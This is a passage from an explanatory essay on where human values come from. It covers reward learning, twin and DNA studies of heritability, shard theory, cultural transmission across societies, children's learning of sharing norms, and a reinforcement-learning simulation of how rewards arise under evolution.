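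USC Dornsife, where one of the researchers, Leor Hackel, works, reports that people began to care more about someone whose joy was linked to their own reward. The effect was subtle but continued when no rewards were involved. This resembles the experiment in which rats kept working for a cue, except that here the cue was another person's happiness.

Like the rats, the participants may still have been relying on an old forecast. Even so, this result comes closer than the dilemma experiments to showing that reward can lead people to value something new for its own sake. It suggests that Joan might care about her mother's happiness partly because, when she was a child, good things happened to her when her mother was happy.

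### Outside the laboratory

Field studies can follow people for much longer. In *The Formation of Prosociality* (2020), Kosse, Deckers and colleagues randomly selected some German primary-school children to have a mentor for a year. The mentored children became more prosocial than a control group, and the difference remained two years later. Random assignment makes it likely that the mentoring caused the change.

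However, a mentor does many things at once, such as setting an example, giving approval and spending time with the child, so the result does not show that rewards were responsible. It also does not show exactly what changed. A child who becomes more trusting and generous may care more about other people, or may have learned that others tend to be kind in return. Testing whether children give anonymously to strangers would help to distinguish these two explanations.

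*Growing Up in a Recession* (Giuliano and Spilimbergo, 2014) is an observational study that combined American survey answers with records of regional economic conditions. People who had lived through a recession in early adulthood were more likely than those who hadn't to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort, and to support government redistribution of income. The differences lasted for years. Because recessions hit some regions harder than others, the researchers could compare people of the same generation, which makes it less likely that the differences reflect only a general change in attitudes.

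This is good evidence that experience can have a lasting effect on people's politics, but it has the same ambiguity as the ferry dilemma. Someone who has always thought that people should get what they earn has a reason to support more redistribution after concluding that incomes depend mostly on luck. To find out whether living through a recession also changes people's ideas of fairness, researchers could test whether those who lived through one want more redistribution than others who hold the same beliefs about luck.

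## How much of the difference is genetic, and can a learning account absorb it?

Experience can change people's moral choices and their politics, but Joan and Peter may also have been born with different inclinations. Behaviour geneticists study this possibility by comparing relatives, most often twins.

### How the twin method works

Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up together, so if identical twins resemble each other in their values more than fraternal twins do, the extra resemblance probably comes from their genes.

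To estimate how much of the difference is genetic, researchers divide the variance in a value into three parts. Heritability, h², is the part associated with genetic differences. The shared environment, c², covers everything non-genetic that makes children in the same home alike. The non-shared environment, e², covers everything that makes even identical twins differ, including measurement error.

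Identical twins have the whole genetic part in common, and fraternal twins have half of it. With r for the correlation within pairs, and MZ and DZ for the technical names of the two kinds of twins (monozygotic and dizygotic), this gives:

rMZ = h² + c²

rDZ = ½h² + c²

Solving for the three parts gives:

h² = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

c² = 2rDZ − rMZ

e² = 1 − rMZ

Suppose twins rate how much they value independence, and their ratings correlate at 0.40 for identical pairs and 0.20 for fraternal pairs. Heritability is then 2 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 40%. The shared environment accounts for 2 × 0.20 − 0.40 = 0%, and the non-shared environment for the remaining 60%. If the fraternal correlation were 0.30 instead, genes and the shared environment would account for 20% each.

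Heritability describes differences within a population, so a heritability of 40% doesn't mean that Peter's genes produced 40% of his independence. *Heritability* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of how many arms people have. Genes are the reason people have two, but the heritability is low because the few exceptions are presumably due mostly to accidents.

The method assumes that people do not treat identical twins more alike because they know the twins are identical. Researchers have checked this by studying parents who were wrong about whether their twins were identical, and the results generally support the assumption. The formulas also assume that the effects of different genes simply add up, which is more doubtful.

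### What twin studies of values have found

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviews all the published twin studies of values. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most studies and for most values. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, but this range makes values look more consistently heritable than they are because it excludes estimates too small or too uncertain to reach significance. The shared environment generally mattered less than genes, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

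Heritability estimates for a single value can vary a lot between studies. *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality* (Schermer, Vernon and colleagues, 2011) describes a 2008 study, led by Schermer, that found no genetic effect on achievement and heritabilities of 10.8% to 38% for the other nine of Schwartz's ten values. In the 2011 study, twins ranked two lists of 18 values, and the estimates ranged from 36% for enjoyment to 63% for prosocial values, with achievement at 43%.

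The simple formulas also fail on the prosocial result. The correlation was 0.68 for identical twins and only 0.06 for fraternal twins, which would give an impossible heritability of 124%. Schermer and colleagues got 63% by fitting a statistical model in which heritability can't exceed 100%. The low fraternal correlation may be a fluke, since it came from only about 50 pairs. It could also mean that combinations of genes matter. Fraternal twins share half of the variants that differ between people but only about a quarter of the pairs of variants, so effects that need a particular pair make identical twins much more alike and fraternal twins only slightly more alike.

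Genetic differences seem to affect values early in life. *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, 2015) studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins, who sorted cartoon stickers by how important the pictured activities were to them. Heritability was 47% for self-enhancement, 31% for conservation and 29% for self-transcendence. It was zero for openness to change, where the shared environment accounted for 19% of the variance.

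Children from religious families cared more about conservation than other children did, yet the estimated effect of the shared environment on conservation was also zero. Parents may have passed on genes that favour both religion and conservation. But with so few pairs, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the home.

### Do parents pass on values by teaching them?

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath added parents to the comparison in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, because twins alone can't show how much children learn from their parents. They surveyed 399 pairs of German twins aged seven to eleven, along with 388 of the mothers and 249 of the fathers. Children get half of each parent's genes. If parents also pass on values by example or instruction, children should resemble them more than the shared genes would predict.

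Parents had little influence on their children's values beyond the genes they passed on. Self-direction, for example, had a heritability of about 40%, so genes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.20 between parent and child. Kandler and colleagues found correlations of 0.12 to 0.24 across the pairings of mothers and fathers with daughters and sons. On average across eight values, parents' influence beyond their genes explained about 1% of the variance.

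The estimates in the table are corrected for measurement error. They do not add up to 100% because of rounding and a small overlap between parents' genes and the homes they create.

| Value | Genes | Parents' influence | Other things twins share | Not shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 62% | 1% | 0% | 31% |
| Achievement | 62% | 0% | 0% | 38% |
| Benevolence | 55% | 1% | 0% | 41% |
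| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 15% | 48% |
| Stimulation | 33% | 0% | 13% | 54% |
| Power | 29% | 4% | 20% | 41% |
| Hedonism | 16% | 0% | 17% | 67% |
| Security | 0% | 6% | 18% | 77% |
| Average | 37% | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Self-direction and benevolence, the values closest to Peter's independence and Joan's loyalty, are among the most heritable in the table. The differences between rows are less certain than they look, because Kandler and colleagues removed effects that weren't statistically significant. For security, another model they tried fitted almost as well and implied a heritability of about 16% before correction for error.

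The near absence of parental influence is surprising, and the finding may understate how much parents affect their children's values. The comparison assumes that the same genes affect values at nine and at forty. If they don't, genes would produce less resemblance between parents and children than the model predicts, and teaching would explain more of the observed resemblance. Parents may also influence their children in different directions, as when one child admires a strict father and another rebels against him. And if nearly all parents teach their children that kindness matters more than power, the lesson could be very effective without explaining any of the differences between children.

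Religion is a partial exception. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite a study that followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood. The heritability of religious values rose from 29% to 41%, while the share due to the common environment fell only slightly, from 44% to 37%.

### Why DNA studies give lower figures

Researchers can now also look for genetic influences in DNA itself. A genome-wide association study tests millions of common variants, one at a time, to see whether people who carry each variant score higher or lower on a trait. The largest recent study of this kind, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (Schwaba et al., 2026), examined personality, which is related to values. It combined 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each of five traits, and identified 1,260 variants associated with these traits.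 All the common variants together explained 4.8 to 9.3% of the variance in each trait, or 9.3 to 13.3% when the analysis was limited to questionnaires of typical reliability.

Twin studies had put the heritability of personality at roughly 50%, according to Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*. Common genetic variants explain less than that, and the gap is similar for some economic preferences. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* cites a study of 134,935 people who chose between smaller rewards soon and larger ones later. Common variants explained about 10% of the differences in their patience.

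Part of the gap between twin and DNA estimates of heritability arises because large DNA studies often have to use short, imprecise questionnaires and miss many rare variants. For personality, Byrnes thinks the gap arises mainly because genes work in combination. Suppose a taste for thrills leads to serious sports injuries mostly in people who also have weak bones. Identical twins share both traits and would have similar injury records, but a study that adds up the effects of single variants would miss much of this combined effect. Twin studies may also exaggerate heritability, though Byrnes doubts this could explain such a large gap.

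DNA studies can also overstate what genes do. If children of poor families have a certain variant more often, the variant will seem to reduce education even if it does nothing. Researchers can remove this error by accounting for the parents' DNA. In one large study that Byrnes describes, a score based on many variants explained 13% of the differences in education between unrelated people, but only 3% after this correction. For height, the share explained by a similar score fell only from 34% to 28%. The same comparison for values would help show whether they behave more like education or height.

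The exact percentages are therefore uncertain. But the twin studies used different questionnaires in several countries and nearly all found some genetic influence on values, so it is hard to believe that there is none.

### Can genes specify what a person cares about?

Shard theory traces values to past rewards and assumes that the inborn part of the process is fairly simple. Some critics think the heritability of values refutes the theory. Part of the dispute is about what genes could do in principle.

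Turner (2022) argues in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that DNA can't contain instructions for wiring the idea of death to a fear circuit, because a child has to learn what death is, and the brain cells that come to represent it probably differ from person to person. Turner says the same of thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or another person's status. Signals from the senses are different. The nerves from the eye arrive at predictable places, so genes could build a circuit that detects a cute face and produces a reward.

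Genes could build a circuit to monitor a concept if that concept ended up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain. Turner replies that people blind from birth use the areas of their brains very differently, so such a circuit would miss their concept of a person. If caring about others required that circuit, people blind from birth would not care about others, but they do.

Turner's critics have suggested other routes. Older brain circuits could become connected to new concepts as a person learns them. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon sets off an old fear response in the body. Genes might also identify a concept by what activates it, just as someone could find the "tree" cells in a brain by showing it trees. Turner was not persuaded, and in August 2022 guessed that there was about a 3% chance that genes have access to several such mental events,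 down from an earlier 8%.

Turner's argument makes it unlikely that genes directly specify a fear of death, but it can't rule out genetic influence on values, and Turner doesn't claim that it does. For example, genes that make loud voices more unpleasant could lead someone to value harmony, even if they don't specify a circuit for detecting the idea of harmony.

One critic, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Turner's argument proves too much. DNA has no access to a finished heart or retina either, yet genes build both, because variants that built better ones spread. This is correct about evolution but doesn't fully answer Turner. The cells of a growing heart follow chemical signals that are much the same in every embryo. It is hard to see what signal could mark the brain cells that will one day represent death, and young children may not have the concept.

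The critic's comparison with lungs is more helpful. Lungs need air to develop properly, and air was reliably present as they evolved. Children have also reliably met other people, fallen over and felt pain, so nearly all of them might learn to care about the same things even though no gene specifies the concepts. Shard theory could accept this as a case of inborn rewards guiding learning. The remaining dispute is over how detailed that guidance is.

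### Can shard theory accept heritable values?

The same critic also noted that political and religious values are moderately heritable, and that some traits, such as intelligence, become more heritable as people grow up. The critic argued that if genes only set up the same few simple rewards in everyone before birth, experience should matter more with age and genes less.

One of shard theory's authors replied that genes probably explain about half the variance in a typical trait, values included. On this view, the theory describes how genes influence values and doesn't predict a particular heritability. The reward system keeps working throughout life and can differ from person to person. The author pointed out that people have domesticated foxes by selective breeding, which would have been impossible if the foxes' reward circuits were all alike.

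The foxes show only that tameness varies genetically. The relevant genes might affect fear or stress hormones instead of reward. The rest of the reply is reasonable, but if shard theory is compatible with a heritability of either 10% or 60%, these studies are hardly evidence for or against it. Accepting the reply also means giving up the idea that everyone has the same innate reward function.

### Inherited rewards and lifelong learning

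Byrnes argues in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* that values could be both learned and heritable because people inherit different reward functions and keep learning throughout their lives. As they change jobs, move house, make friends and fall in love, they try out many ways of living and tend to settle into the ones they find most rewarding.

Suppose that Joan's and Peter's parents both praise their children for being sociable, and that the praise is worth +3 to each child. Company itself is worth +4 to Joan and −1 to Peter, and being alone is worth 0 to both. At home, company brings Joan 7 and Peter 2, so both seek it out. Once they leave home, nobody praises them for it. Under the update rule with α at 0.5, Peter's estimate of the value of company drops from 2 to 0.5 after one more experience of it and to −0.25 after another, and he begins to keep to himself. Joan's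 drops from 7 towards 4, and she stays sociable. Their inherited difference therefore shows in their behaviour only in adulthood, after the praise has stopped.

Byrnes adds that parents control only a small part of a child's rewards. They can't see what a child is thinking, so they may praise a child who has only avoided getting caught. A child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded as each one occurs, perhaps 3,000 times a day in Byrnes's illustration. Parents may offer praise only a few times a day, and the child might not like it. This would help explain why Kandler and colleagues found so little parental influence.

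Many American adults changed their minds about gay marriage, which gives some support to the idea that people go on learning. But some early learning lasts. Byrnes acknowledges that childhood phobias sometimes persist and regional accents usually do, and that a shared upbringing strongly affects which religion or political party people belong to. Loyalty to a family might be more like a religious affiliation than a taste for company.

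The argument also requires people to explore enough to find out what suits them, which the learners in the sampling trap failed to do. One reader of Byrnes's essay made the related objection that there are too many possible ways of living to explore in a lifetime. Twin studies can't settle how often people get stuck, because if one identical twin falls into a trap and the other doesn't, the difference counts as non-shared environment, which accounts for a large part of the variation between people.

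The claim about inherited rewards is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Schermer and colleagues found signs that some of the same genes affect both values and personality. For instance, genes associated with an independent personality also seemed to make people value self-direction. Both could come from finding independence rewarding, but the questionnaires may have measured nearly the same thing twice. Schermer and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to show how strong the genetic connection is.

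Genes could also affect values in people whose reward functions are identical. Another reader of Byrnes's essay gives the example of someone genetically likely to be small and weak, who has more reason to learn to fear aggressive people and wild activities because they are more dangerous for that person. A better test of Byrnes's idea would be to measure how strongly young twins react to approval, novelty and pain, and see whether those reactions explain why identical twins later have similar values.

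A learning account can absorb the heritability of values, as long as it lets genes affect what people find rewarding or what happens to them. The twin evidence makes it very unlikely that Joan and Peter differ only because of events that had nothing to do with their genes.

### When genes work through experience

Twin studies count a difference as genetic even if experience produced it, provided the genes led to the experience. Byrnes takes an extreme example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks. In a society that despised red-haired children, families would neglect them, schools would discriminate against them, and many would do badly on intelligence tests. The genes for red hair would then look like genes for low intelligence, although the cause was how other people treated the children.

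Something similar could happen with values in ordinary families. Suppose Peter was a restless child, so his parents often sent him out to play by himself, and he came to love being on his own. An identical twin would probably have been just as restless and spent as much time outside. A fraternal twin might have been calmer and stayed in. Peter learned his independence from experience, but a twin study would attribute part of it to genes.

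A heritability of 40% is compatible with people learning all of their values. The percentages for genes and environment describe where differences between people come from, and a single reinforcement history can contribute to both percentages.

### Why the figures don't carry over to other cultures

Kandler and colleagues recruited all their twins in two German states. Influences that reached every child there, such as a national school curriculum or a common language, cannot explain why the twins differed. If Germans on average valued tradition less than people in another country, the whole gap could be cultural even if valuing tradition were highly heritable within both countries.

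Heritability also changes when circumstances do. Suppose genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance to a value and environmental differences contribute 6. The heritability is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. If children's lives become more alike and the environmental part falls to 3, heritability rises to 4 ÷ 7, or about 57%, even though the genes have the same effects as before. A study that included children from very different societies might find a much lower figure.

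### Chance in development

About 65% of the variance in the values that Kandler and colleagues measured was not shared by twins. Correcting for measurement error reduced this to 50%. The true figure is probably lower still, because their correction relied on how consistently people answered similar questions in one sitting, so it would not have removed the effects of a bad mood that lasted the whole time.

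A learning account would predict that personal experience explains much of the remaining difference, because twins can meet the same rewards in a different order or be thinking about different things when a reward arrives. But when researchers measured differences in how parents, friends and teachers treated siblings, they could not statistically distinguish the effects on behaviour from zero, according to a review that Byrnes cites. The experiences that matter may be too small and varied for anyone to record, or much of the remaining difference may not come from experience.

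Chance could affect the brain directly. Nerve cells don't grow exactly the same way twice, even from the same genetic instructions, and infections may affect only one twin. New mutations make a small contribution too. One study that Byrnes cites found that identical twins differ by about 360 of them on average.

Animal experiments show that genes and upbringing don't determine all differences in behavior. The Amazon molly is a fish that reproduces by cloning, so a mother's offspring are genetically identical. Biologists moved newborn mollies into separate, nearly identical tanks on the day they were born. The fish still developed consistent differences in how active they were, and fish raised with more company did not differ more from one another. Tiny differences before birth or between the tanks may have contributed. Being active is also very different from valuing independence, but the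 result makes it harder to assume that every difference between identical twins is learned.

In another experiment, 40 genetically identical mice lived together for three months in a large enclosure with plenty to explore. Some came to roam much more widely than others, and the differences grew over time. A mouse that happened to explore a little more at the start would have come across different things from its neighbours, and those could have given it more reason to explore. If children develop in a similar way, an accident in the growth of Peter's brain could have led him towards the experiences that taught him to value independence.

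## Why do whole societies differ in their values?

An accident in the growth of Peter's brain might explain why he differs from his neighbours, but not why far more people value obedience in children in Pakistan than in Australia, because such accidents should average out over millions of people. When whole societies differ, something must have influenced many of their members in the same way. People in each society may have been rewarded for different things or may have copied different people, and it is often hard to tell which.

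### Rewards that change values, and imitation that preserves them

Rigoli and Lennon connect two learning processes found in experiments, conditioned reinforcement and imitation, to the structure of a society. They define structure as the society's geography, technology, economy, laws and institutions, which together determine what experiences are common there.

The main example is a serf in medieval France, who has to hand over part of his harvest to a lord who also runs the local court. The lord punishes him when he disobeys, and he sees his neighbours punished too. After enough of this, he comes to value obedience to authority for its own sake. Stories can add to what people learn this way. A child who hears *Little Red Riding Hood* learns what happens to people who aren't shrewd, without having to experience it.

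The serf also adopts values from the people around him, most of whom obey. Whom he copies depends partly on what his culture believes. Medieval Europeans thought birth fixed a person's place in society, so a serf probably saw nobles as too unlike him to imitate, despite their high status. Rigoli and Lennon suspect that people of low status are more likely to copy the rich today, because the prevailing view is that all citizens are equal.

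When the structure of society changes, so do the rewards, and some people begin to acquire new values. Most people still hold the old values at first, so anyone who copies the majority will keep them. Rigoli and Lennon speculate that this happened in the English textile industry at the start of the Industrial Revolution. A few employers profited from new machines and came to value innovation and efficiency, while more followed the majority and kept the guilds' values of tradition and regulation. This delay may be useful because giving up values that have worked so far is risky, and people cooperate more easily when they want the same things. Imitation could also explain why some rituals and taboos survive long after anyone gains from them.

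Values can change the structure of society in turn. The sociologist Max Weber argued that Protestant merchants' belief in thrift helped create capitalism, and later writers have added that capitalism then gave the same class a taste for luxury. Outside events can also change a society's structure. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, which gave the surviving peasants more bargaining power with their landlords. Some historians say that peasants then came to want freedom, and that they often revolted in the following decades.

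The revolts don't show that the peasants' values had changed, though. The peasants may have wanted freedom all along and rebelled once they had a chance of getting it. Rigoli and Lennon recognise this kind of problem when they note that someone who copies a prestigious person's haircut may like the haircut itself or only want the prestige. Their framework is a theory built on earlier findings, and they report no new data to test it.

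### How copying can drive similar groups apart

Imitation mostly slows change in Rigoli and Lennon's account. It can also create differences between groups that face exactly the same rewards, if people are disproportionately likely to copy the majority. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, described this with a simple model:

p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

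Here p is the share of a group that holds some value, p′ is the share after one round of learning, and D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. You can think of D as the proportion of learners who look at three people chosen at random and side with the majority. Everyone else copies one random person, which on average leaves the share unchanged.

Suppose 60% of a village values loyalty above independence, and D is 0.3. The chance that at least two people out of three hold the majority view is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The new share is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.648, or about 61.4%. In a second village that starts at 40%, the share falls to about 38.6%. After ten rounds, about 83% of the first village and 17% of the second value loyalty above independence, although people in both villages learn in the same way and nobody gained anything by choosing one value over the other.

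The initial difference could be an accident, such as which families founded each village. But conformity drives groups apart only if they start on opposite sides of 50%. Villages that started at 60% and 90% would both approach 100% and become more alike. Migration also works against divergence. If a tenth of each village moved to the other before every round, the gap between 60% and 40% would shrink. The model also leaves out rewards, which could overcome conformity if holding one of the values made people worse off.

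### One psychology in different surroundings

Societies might also differ because people everywhere inherit the same set of conditional responses, and their surroundings determine which ones appear. Evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides have emphasised this possibility, which they call evoked culture. Suppose, for example, that people tend to share food widely when getting it depends on luck, and to keep it in the family when it depends on effort. Hunters with unpredictable catches would then be more generous than gardeners with reliable crops, even if nobody in either society had copied anyone.

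One finding about children who live through a civil war would fit this view. *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) cites research finding that children exposed to war between the ages of 7 and 12 share much more equally afterwards, and that the effect seems to last. Exposure between 3 and 6 has no such effect. An inborn response to danger could produce this, but so could learning during the war that people need each other.

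Evoked responses and ordinary learning from rewards are difficult to tell apart, because both depend on the conditions people live in. Either is easier to distinguish from transmission, in which people get their values from other people. A group that moves to a new place should come to resemble the locals if conditions explain everything, but should keep some of its old values if people transmit them. The children of migrants are more informative than the migrants themselves, whose values may still reflect the conditions of their own childhoods.

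Schwartz describes a study by the sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler that bears on the French serf. They compared ethnic groups in the United States whose ancestors came from different European countries. Some of these countries never had serfdom, and in others it ended at various times between 1600 and 1861. The more recently serfdom had ended in a group's ancestral country, the less the group valued autonomy. No lord had punished these people for disobedience, so if serfdom was the cause, earlier generations must have passed its effects on. However, the groups could also have differed in other ways, such as when they arrived and what work they found.

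Schwartz concludes that we should look for the causes of national differences in the distant past, and is wary of explanations based on present conditions such as wealth. Wealth may encourage autonomy, but autonomy may also encourage the innovation that makes a country rich. In 64 countries, autonomy scores explained 19% of the change in wealth per person between 1950 and 2004. This is weak evidence that values came first, because the scores Schwartz used were from 1995, near the end of the period.

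### Rice farms and wheat farms

The best test of whether conditions change values would be to randomly assign people to different ways of life. The Chinese government came close to this in the 1950s, when it founded two state farms 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia. They had almost the same climate and the same administration, but most of the land on one farm was too high above the Yellow River to irrigate economically, so it grew wheat while the other grew rice.

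Rice takes about twice as much labour as wheat, and rice farmers have to share irrigation channels. According to the "rice theory", this makes people more dependent on one another and so more collectivist, meaning they put more weight on close relationships and the duties that come with them. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) tested 104 people from a rice farm and 130 from a wheat farm. The government had sent veterans, ordinary citizens and educated young people to both farms, apparently without regard to their background. Only one of the 234 had been born in a province that mainly grows rice, so the two groups are unlikely to have differed genetically or brought different farming cultures with them.

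One task measured loyalty. Participants imagined doing business with a friend who turned out to be honest or dishonest, and then with a stranger who behaved in the same two ways. They could pay a little to reward honesty or punish dishonesty. Talhelm and Dong calculated how far people favoured the friend:

loyalty = (reward for friend − punishment of friend) − (reward for stranger − punishment of stranger)

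If someone gives an honest friend 600 yuan and an honest stranger 400, and takes 200 from a dishonest friend and 500 from a dishonest stranger, their score is (600 − 200) − (400 − 500) = 500.

The rice farmers favoured their friends more, by the equivalent of about $24. An earlier study found a gap of $50 between Singapore and the United States. The largest difference was that the rice farmers punished the dishonest stranger more harshly, so this kind of loyalty involves more than devotion to friends. Joan stands by her own friends and thinks poorly of people who drop theirs, but she might not score especially high on this measure.

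In another task, people drew circles to represent themselves and their relatives. Rice farmers drew themselves smaller relative to their families than wheat farmers did. When they drew friends instead, the difference was not statistically significant. In the third task, people chose which of two pictures went with another picture. For example, they could match a rabbit with a carrot, which it eats, or with a cat, which is also an animal. Rice farmers chose by relationship more often than wheat farmers, but the difference was significant only after Talhelm and Dong adjusted for characteristics such as age and the mother's education.

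These effects were small. The farm people lived on accounted for about 3% of the variance in loyalty and about 3% in the family drawings. Talhelm and Dong did not register their analysis in advance, and participants were volunteers. They also compared only one farm of each kind, so any other difference between the two farms could be responsible. Even so, this is much better evidence than a comparison of southern and northern China, which differ in climate, history and much else besides crops.

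Differing incentives seem to have started the divergence, because almost none of the settlers came from places with a rice culture to pass on. Transmission may have helped sustain it. The rice farm is short of water, so it rotates farmers onto dry-land crops. The 38% of its participants who had grown no rice that year were about as collectivist as the others. Talhelm and Dong infer that the differences come from accumulated experience and shared norms. But those farmers had grown rice in other years and would again, so they still had good reason to stay on close terms with their neighbours. Nearly three-quarters of all the participants had grown up on the farms, and some may have learned their values from their parents rather than from the work.

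Similar differences exist among Chinese university students and café customers who have never farmed. These are harder to explain unless values are passed on from other people, though rice regions also have more family clans, which may themselves reward loyalty. Clans may partly explain why the difference in the picture task was only 28% as large between the two farms as between northern and southern China.

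### Cousin marriage and the medieval Church

A more ambitious theory traces the individualism of Western countries to medieval marriage law. In most farming societies, people lived in large networks of relatives, often held together by marriage between cousins. In late antiquity, the branch of Christianity that became the Roman Catholic Church began to restrict cousin marriage, and it eventually banned marriage even between sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy and legal adoption, and often required newly married couples to set up their own households. By about 1500, much of Europe lived in small nuclear families.

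Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues (2019), in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation*, argue that this changed people's psychology. A dense family network rewards conformity and loyalty to relatives. Someone without one has to deal with strangers, and does better by being independent and impartial. The researchers calculated how long each country's population had been exposed to the medieval Church and compared this with measures including surveys, laboratory games and diplomats' unpaid parking tickets in New York. Longer exposure was associated with a more individualistic and impartial psychology (a correlation of 0.63 on a scale combining 17 measures). Exposure to the Eastern Church, which never adopted the broad ban on cousin marriage, had no clear relationship with psychology once the researchers controlled for geography.

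Countries differ in so many ways that these correlations can't establish the cause, as Schulz and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared adult children of immigrants living in the same European countries. Those whose parents came from places with longer exposure to the Western Church, or with weaker kinship ties, tended to be more individualistic, less conforming and more trusting of strangers. Growing up in the same country had not removed the difference, so conditions in the wider society can't fully explain it. Part of the difference came from the parents, who may have passed on their values, or may have kept up old family obligations and rewarded their children for meeting them.

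Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, question the theory's first step, that the Church weakened kinship. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) The bans may have followed changes that were already under way, and there is evidence that monogamy was common in Europe thousands of years before the Church. The measure of exposure also counts only the years in which a Christian ruler enforced the Church's family policies, and rulers may have been more willing to enforce them where family ties were already loose.

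Passmore and Watts also reanalysed the data. Countries with a common ancestry tend to resemble each other, so treating them as independent cases makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the original analysis, each century under the Western Church was associated with kinship ties 0.24 standard deviations weaker. Passmore and Watts got 0.23 when they repeated the analysis, but only 0.06 when they used a family tree of languages to account for shared ancestry. Over five centuries, this reduces the expected difference in kinship strength from 1.15 standard deviations to 0.3.

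The reduction is serious but doesn't refute the theory. The remaining effect was in the predicted direction, and the language tree was rough. If the Church spread mainly among peoples with related languages, adjusting for language might also remove some of its real influence. Schulz and colleagues had adjusted for geographical closeness and shared ancestry when they related the Church to psychology, and most of those relationships held up. The reanalysis also did not test whether strong kinship ties make people less individualistic, which could be true whatever weakened the ties.

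The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes raises a different objection to the book about the theory by Joseph Henrich, one of Schulz's co-authors. In a commentary published with Henrich's *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data* (2022), Fuentes doubts that researchers can compare "trust" or "fairness" across cultures and centuries using definitions from one Western tradition. He also criticizes the book for saying almost nothing about slavery and colonialism, although they helped make Western countries rich. This second criticism affects Henrich's explanation of Western prosperity more than the claim that family structure shapes values.

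### How children learn what their society expects

If people transmit values, children must at some point start to follow the norms of their own society. House and colleagues looked for that point in eight societies, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to city dwellers in Berlin. They asked 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults either to keep two rewards or to keep one and give the other to an anonymous person of about the same age. About 54% of the American adults shared, compared with 20% of the Hadza adults.

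Adults were more likely to share if they thought sharing was right and, regardless of their own view, if other people in their society thought so. From about the age of 8, children's choices began to follow those of adults in their own society, and the pattern was clear by about 10. But in Pune, India, and on the Pacific island of Tanna, older children shared less than adults did, perhaps because the adults disagreed about what was right.

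In six of the societies, House and colleagues also tried to change the norm. Before choosing, each child watched a video in which a local adult said that sharing was right, that keeping both rewards was right, or that either was fine. According to their statistical model, a child who would share half the time after the neutral video would share about 81% of the time after the generous one and about 27% after the selfish one. The response to these messages developed in much the same way in all six societies, but it appeared earlier in Berlin and Phoenix, Arizona.

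The rewards were the same after every video, so material incentives can't explain this effect. Children must have responded to what someone else said was right. A shared ability to learn in this way could produce opposite values in societies with opposite norms. However, the children may only have wanted to please an adult, and the experiment didn't test whether they would still follow the norm a week later.

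Other research suggests that this readiness to learn norms extends beyond a single game. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), 603 children in six societies began to punish other people's selfishness in middle childhood, again at similar ages.

The BaYaka and the Bandongo live in the same villages in the Republic of the Congo but have different norms about sharing. Among the BaYaka, who are foragers, anyone who has food must share it, and others may demand a portion. The Bandongo, who fish and farm, treat resources as family property, owe help to particular relatives and keep track of debts. In *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, Lew-Levy, Maurits and colleagues (2026) used a sharing game with 179 children and adults and found that children learned how to share within their own group and with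 the other group in middle childhood. The researchers had expected them to learn how to share within their own group first.

In interviews, Bandongo adults mostly said that people had taught them these norms, while BaYaka adults mostly said that they had learned by watching and imitating. Memories of childhood may be unreliable, but both groups described learning from other people. Even if children now learn the norms this way, differing incentives could have produced the differences between them. The two peoples share a river, a forest and a village, but they make their living in different ways. A forager with more meat than his family can eat loses little by giving some away, while a farmer who gives away stored manioc may need it later.

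## Did evolution give everyone the same objective?

The BaYaka and the Bandongo follow different rules about food, but both peoples, like everyone else, descend from ancestors who had children and kept some of them alive. Natural selection favoured inherited traits that helped them do this. One could conclude that everyone has the same objective, to reproduce, and that Joan's loyalty and Peter's independence are two ways of pursuing it.

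Most people do not want to have as many descendants as possible. Many use contraception, and few of the men who could father dozens of children by donating sperm try to. Experiments with simulated learners help explain how selection can produce motives other than the desire to reproduce.

### Why a learner needs other rewards

Reproductive success comes too late to learn from. A six-year-old has to learn what to eat and whom to trust decades before she could know how many grandchildren she will have. She needs signals that arrive within seconds or hours, and her innate reward function supplies them.

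Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give each simulated creature, or agent, two kinds of score. Fitness is a single score for its whole life, and the agent doesn't learn from it. Reward arrives at every moment, and it is all the agent learns from. The researchers then look for the reward function that produces the fittest lives:

best reward function = the *r* with the highest average F(*h*)

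Here *r* is a candidate reward function, *h* is everything that happens in the life of an agent that learns from *r*, and F(*h*) is the fitness of that life. The average is over all the environments the agent might face. The definition does not require *r* to resemble F.

In one simulation, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares. Food is always in one corner and water in another, but the corners change from one life to the next. Eating stops the agent's hunger for a single step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to its fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

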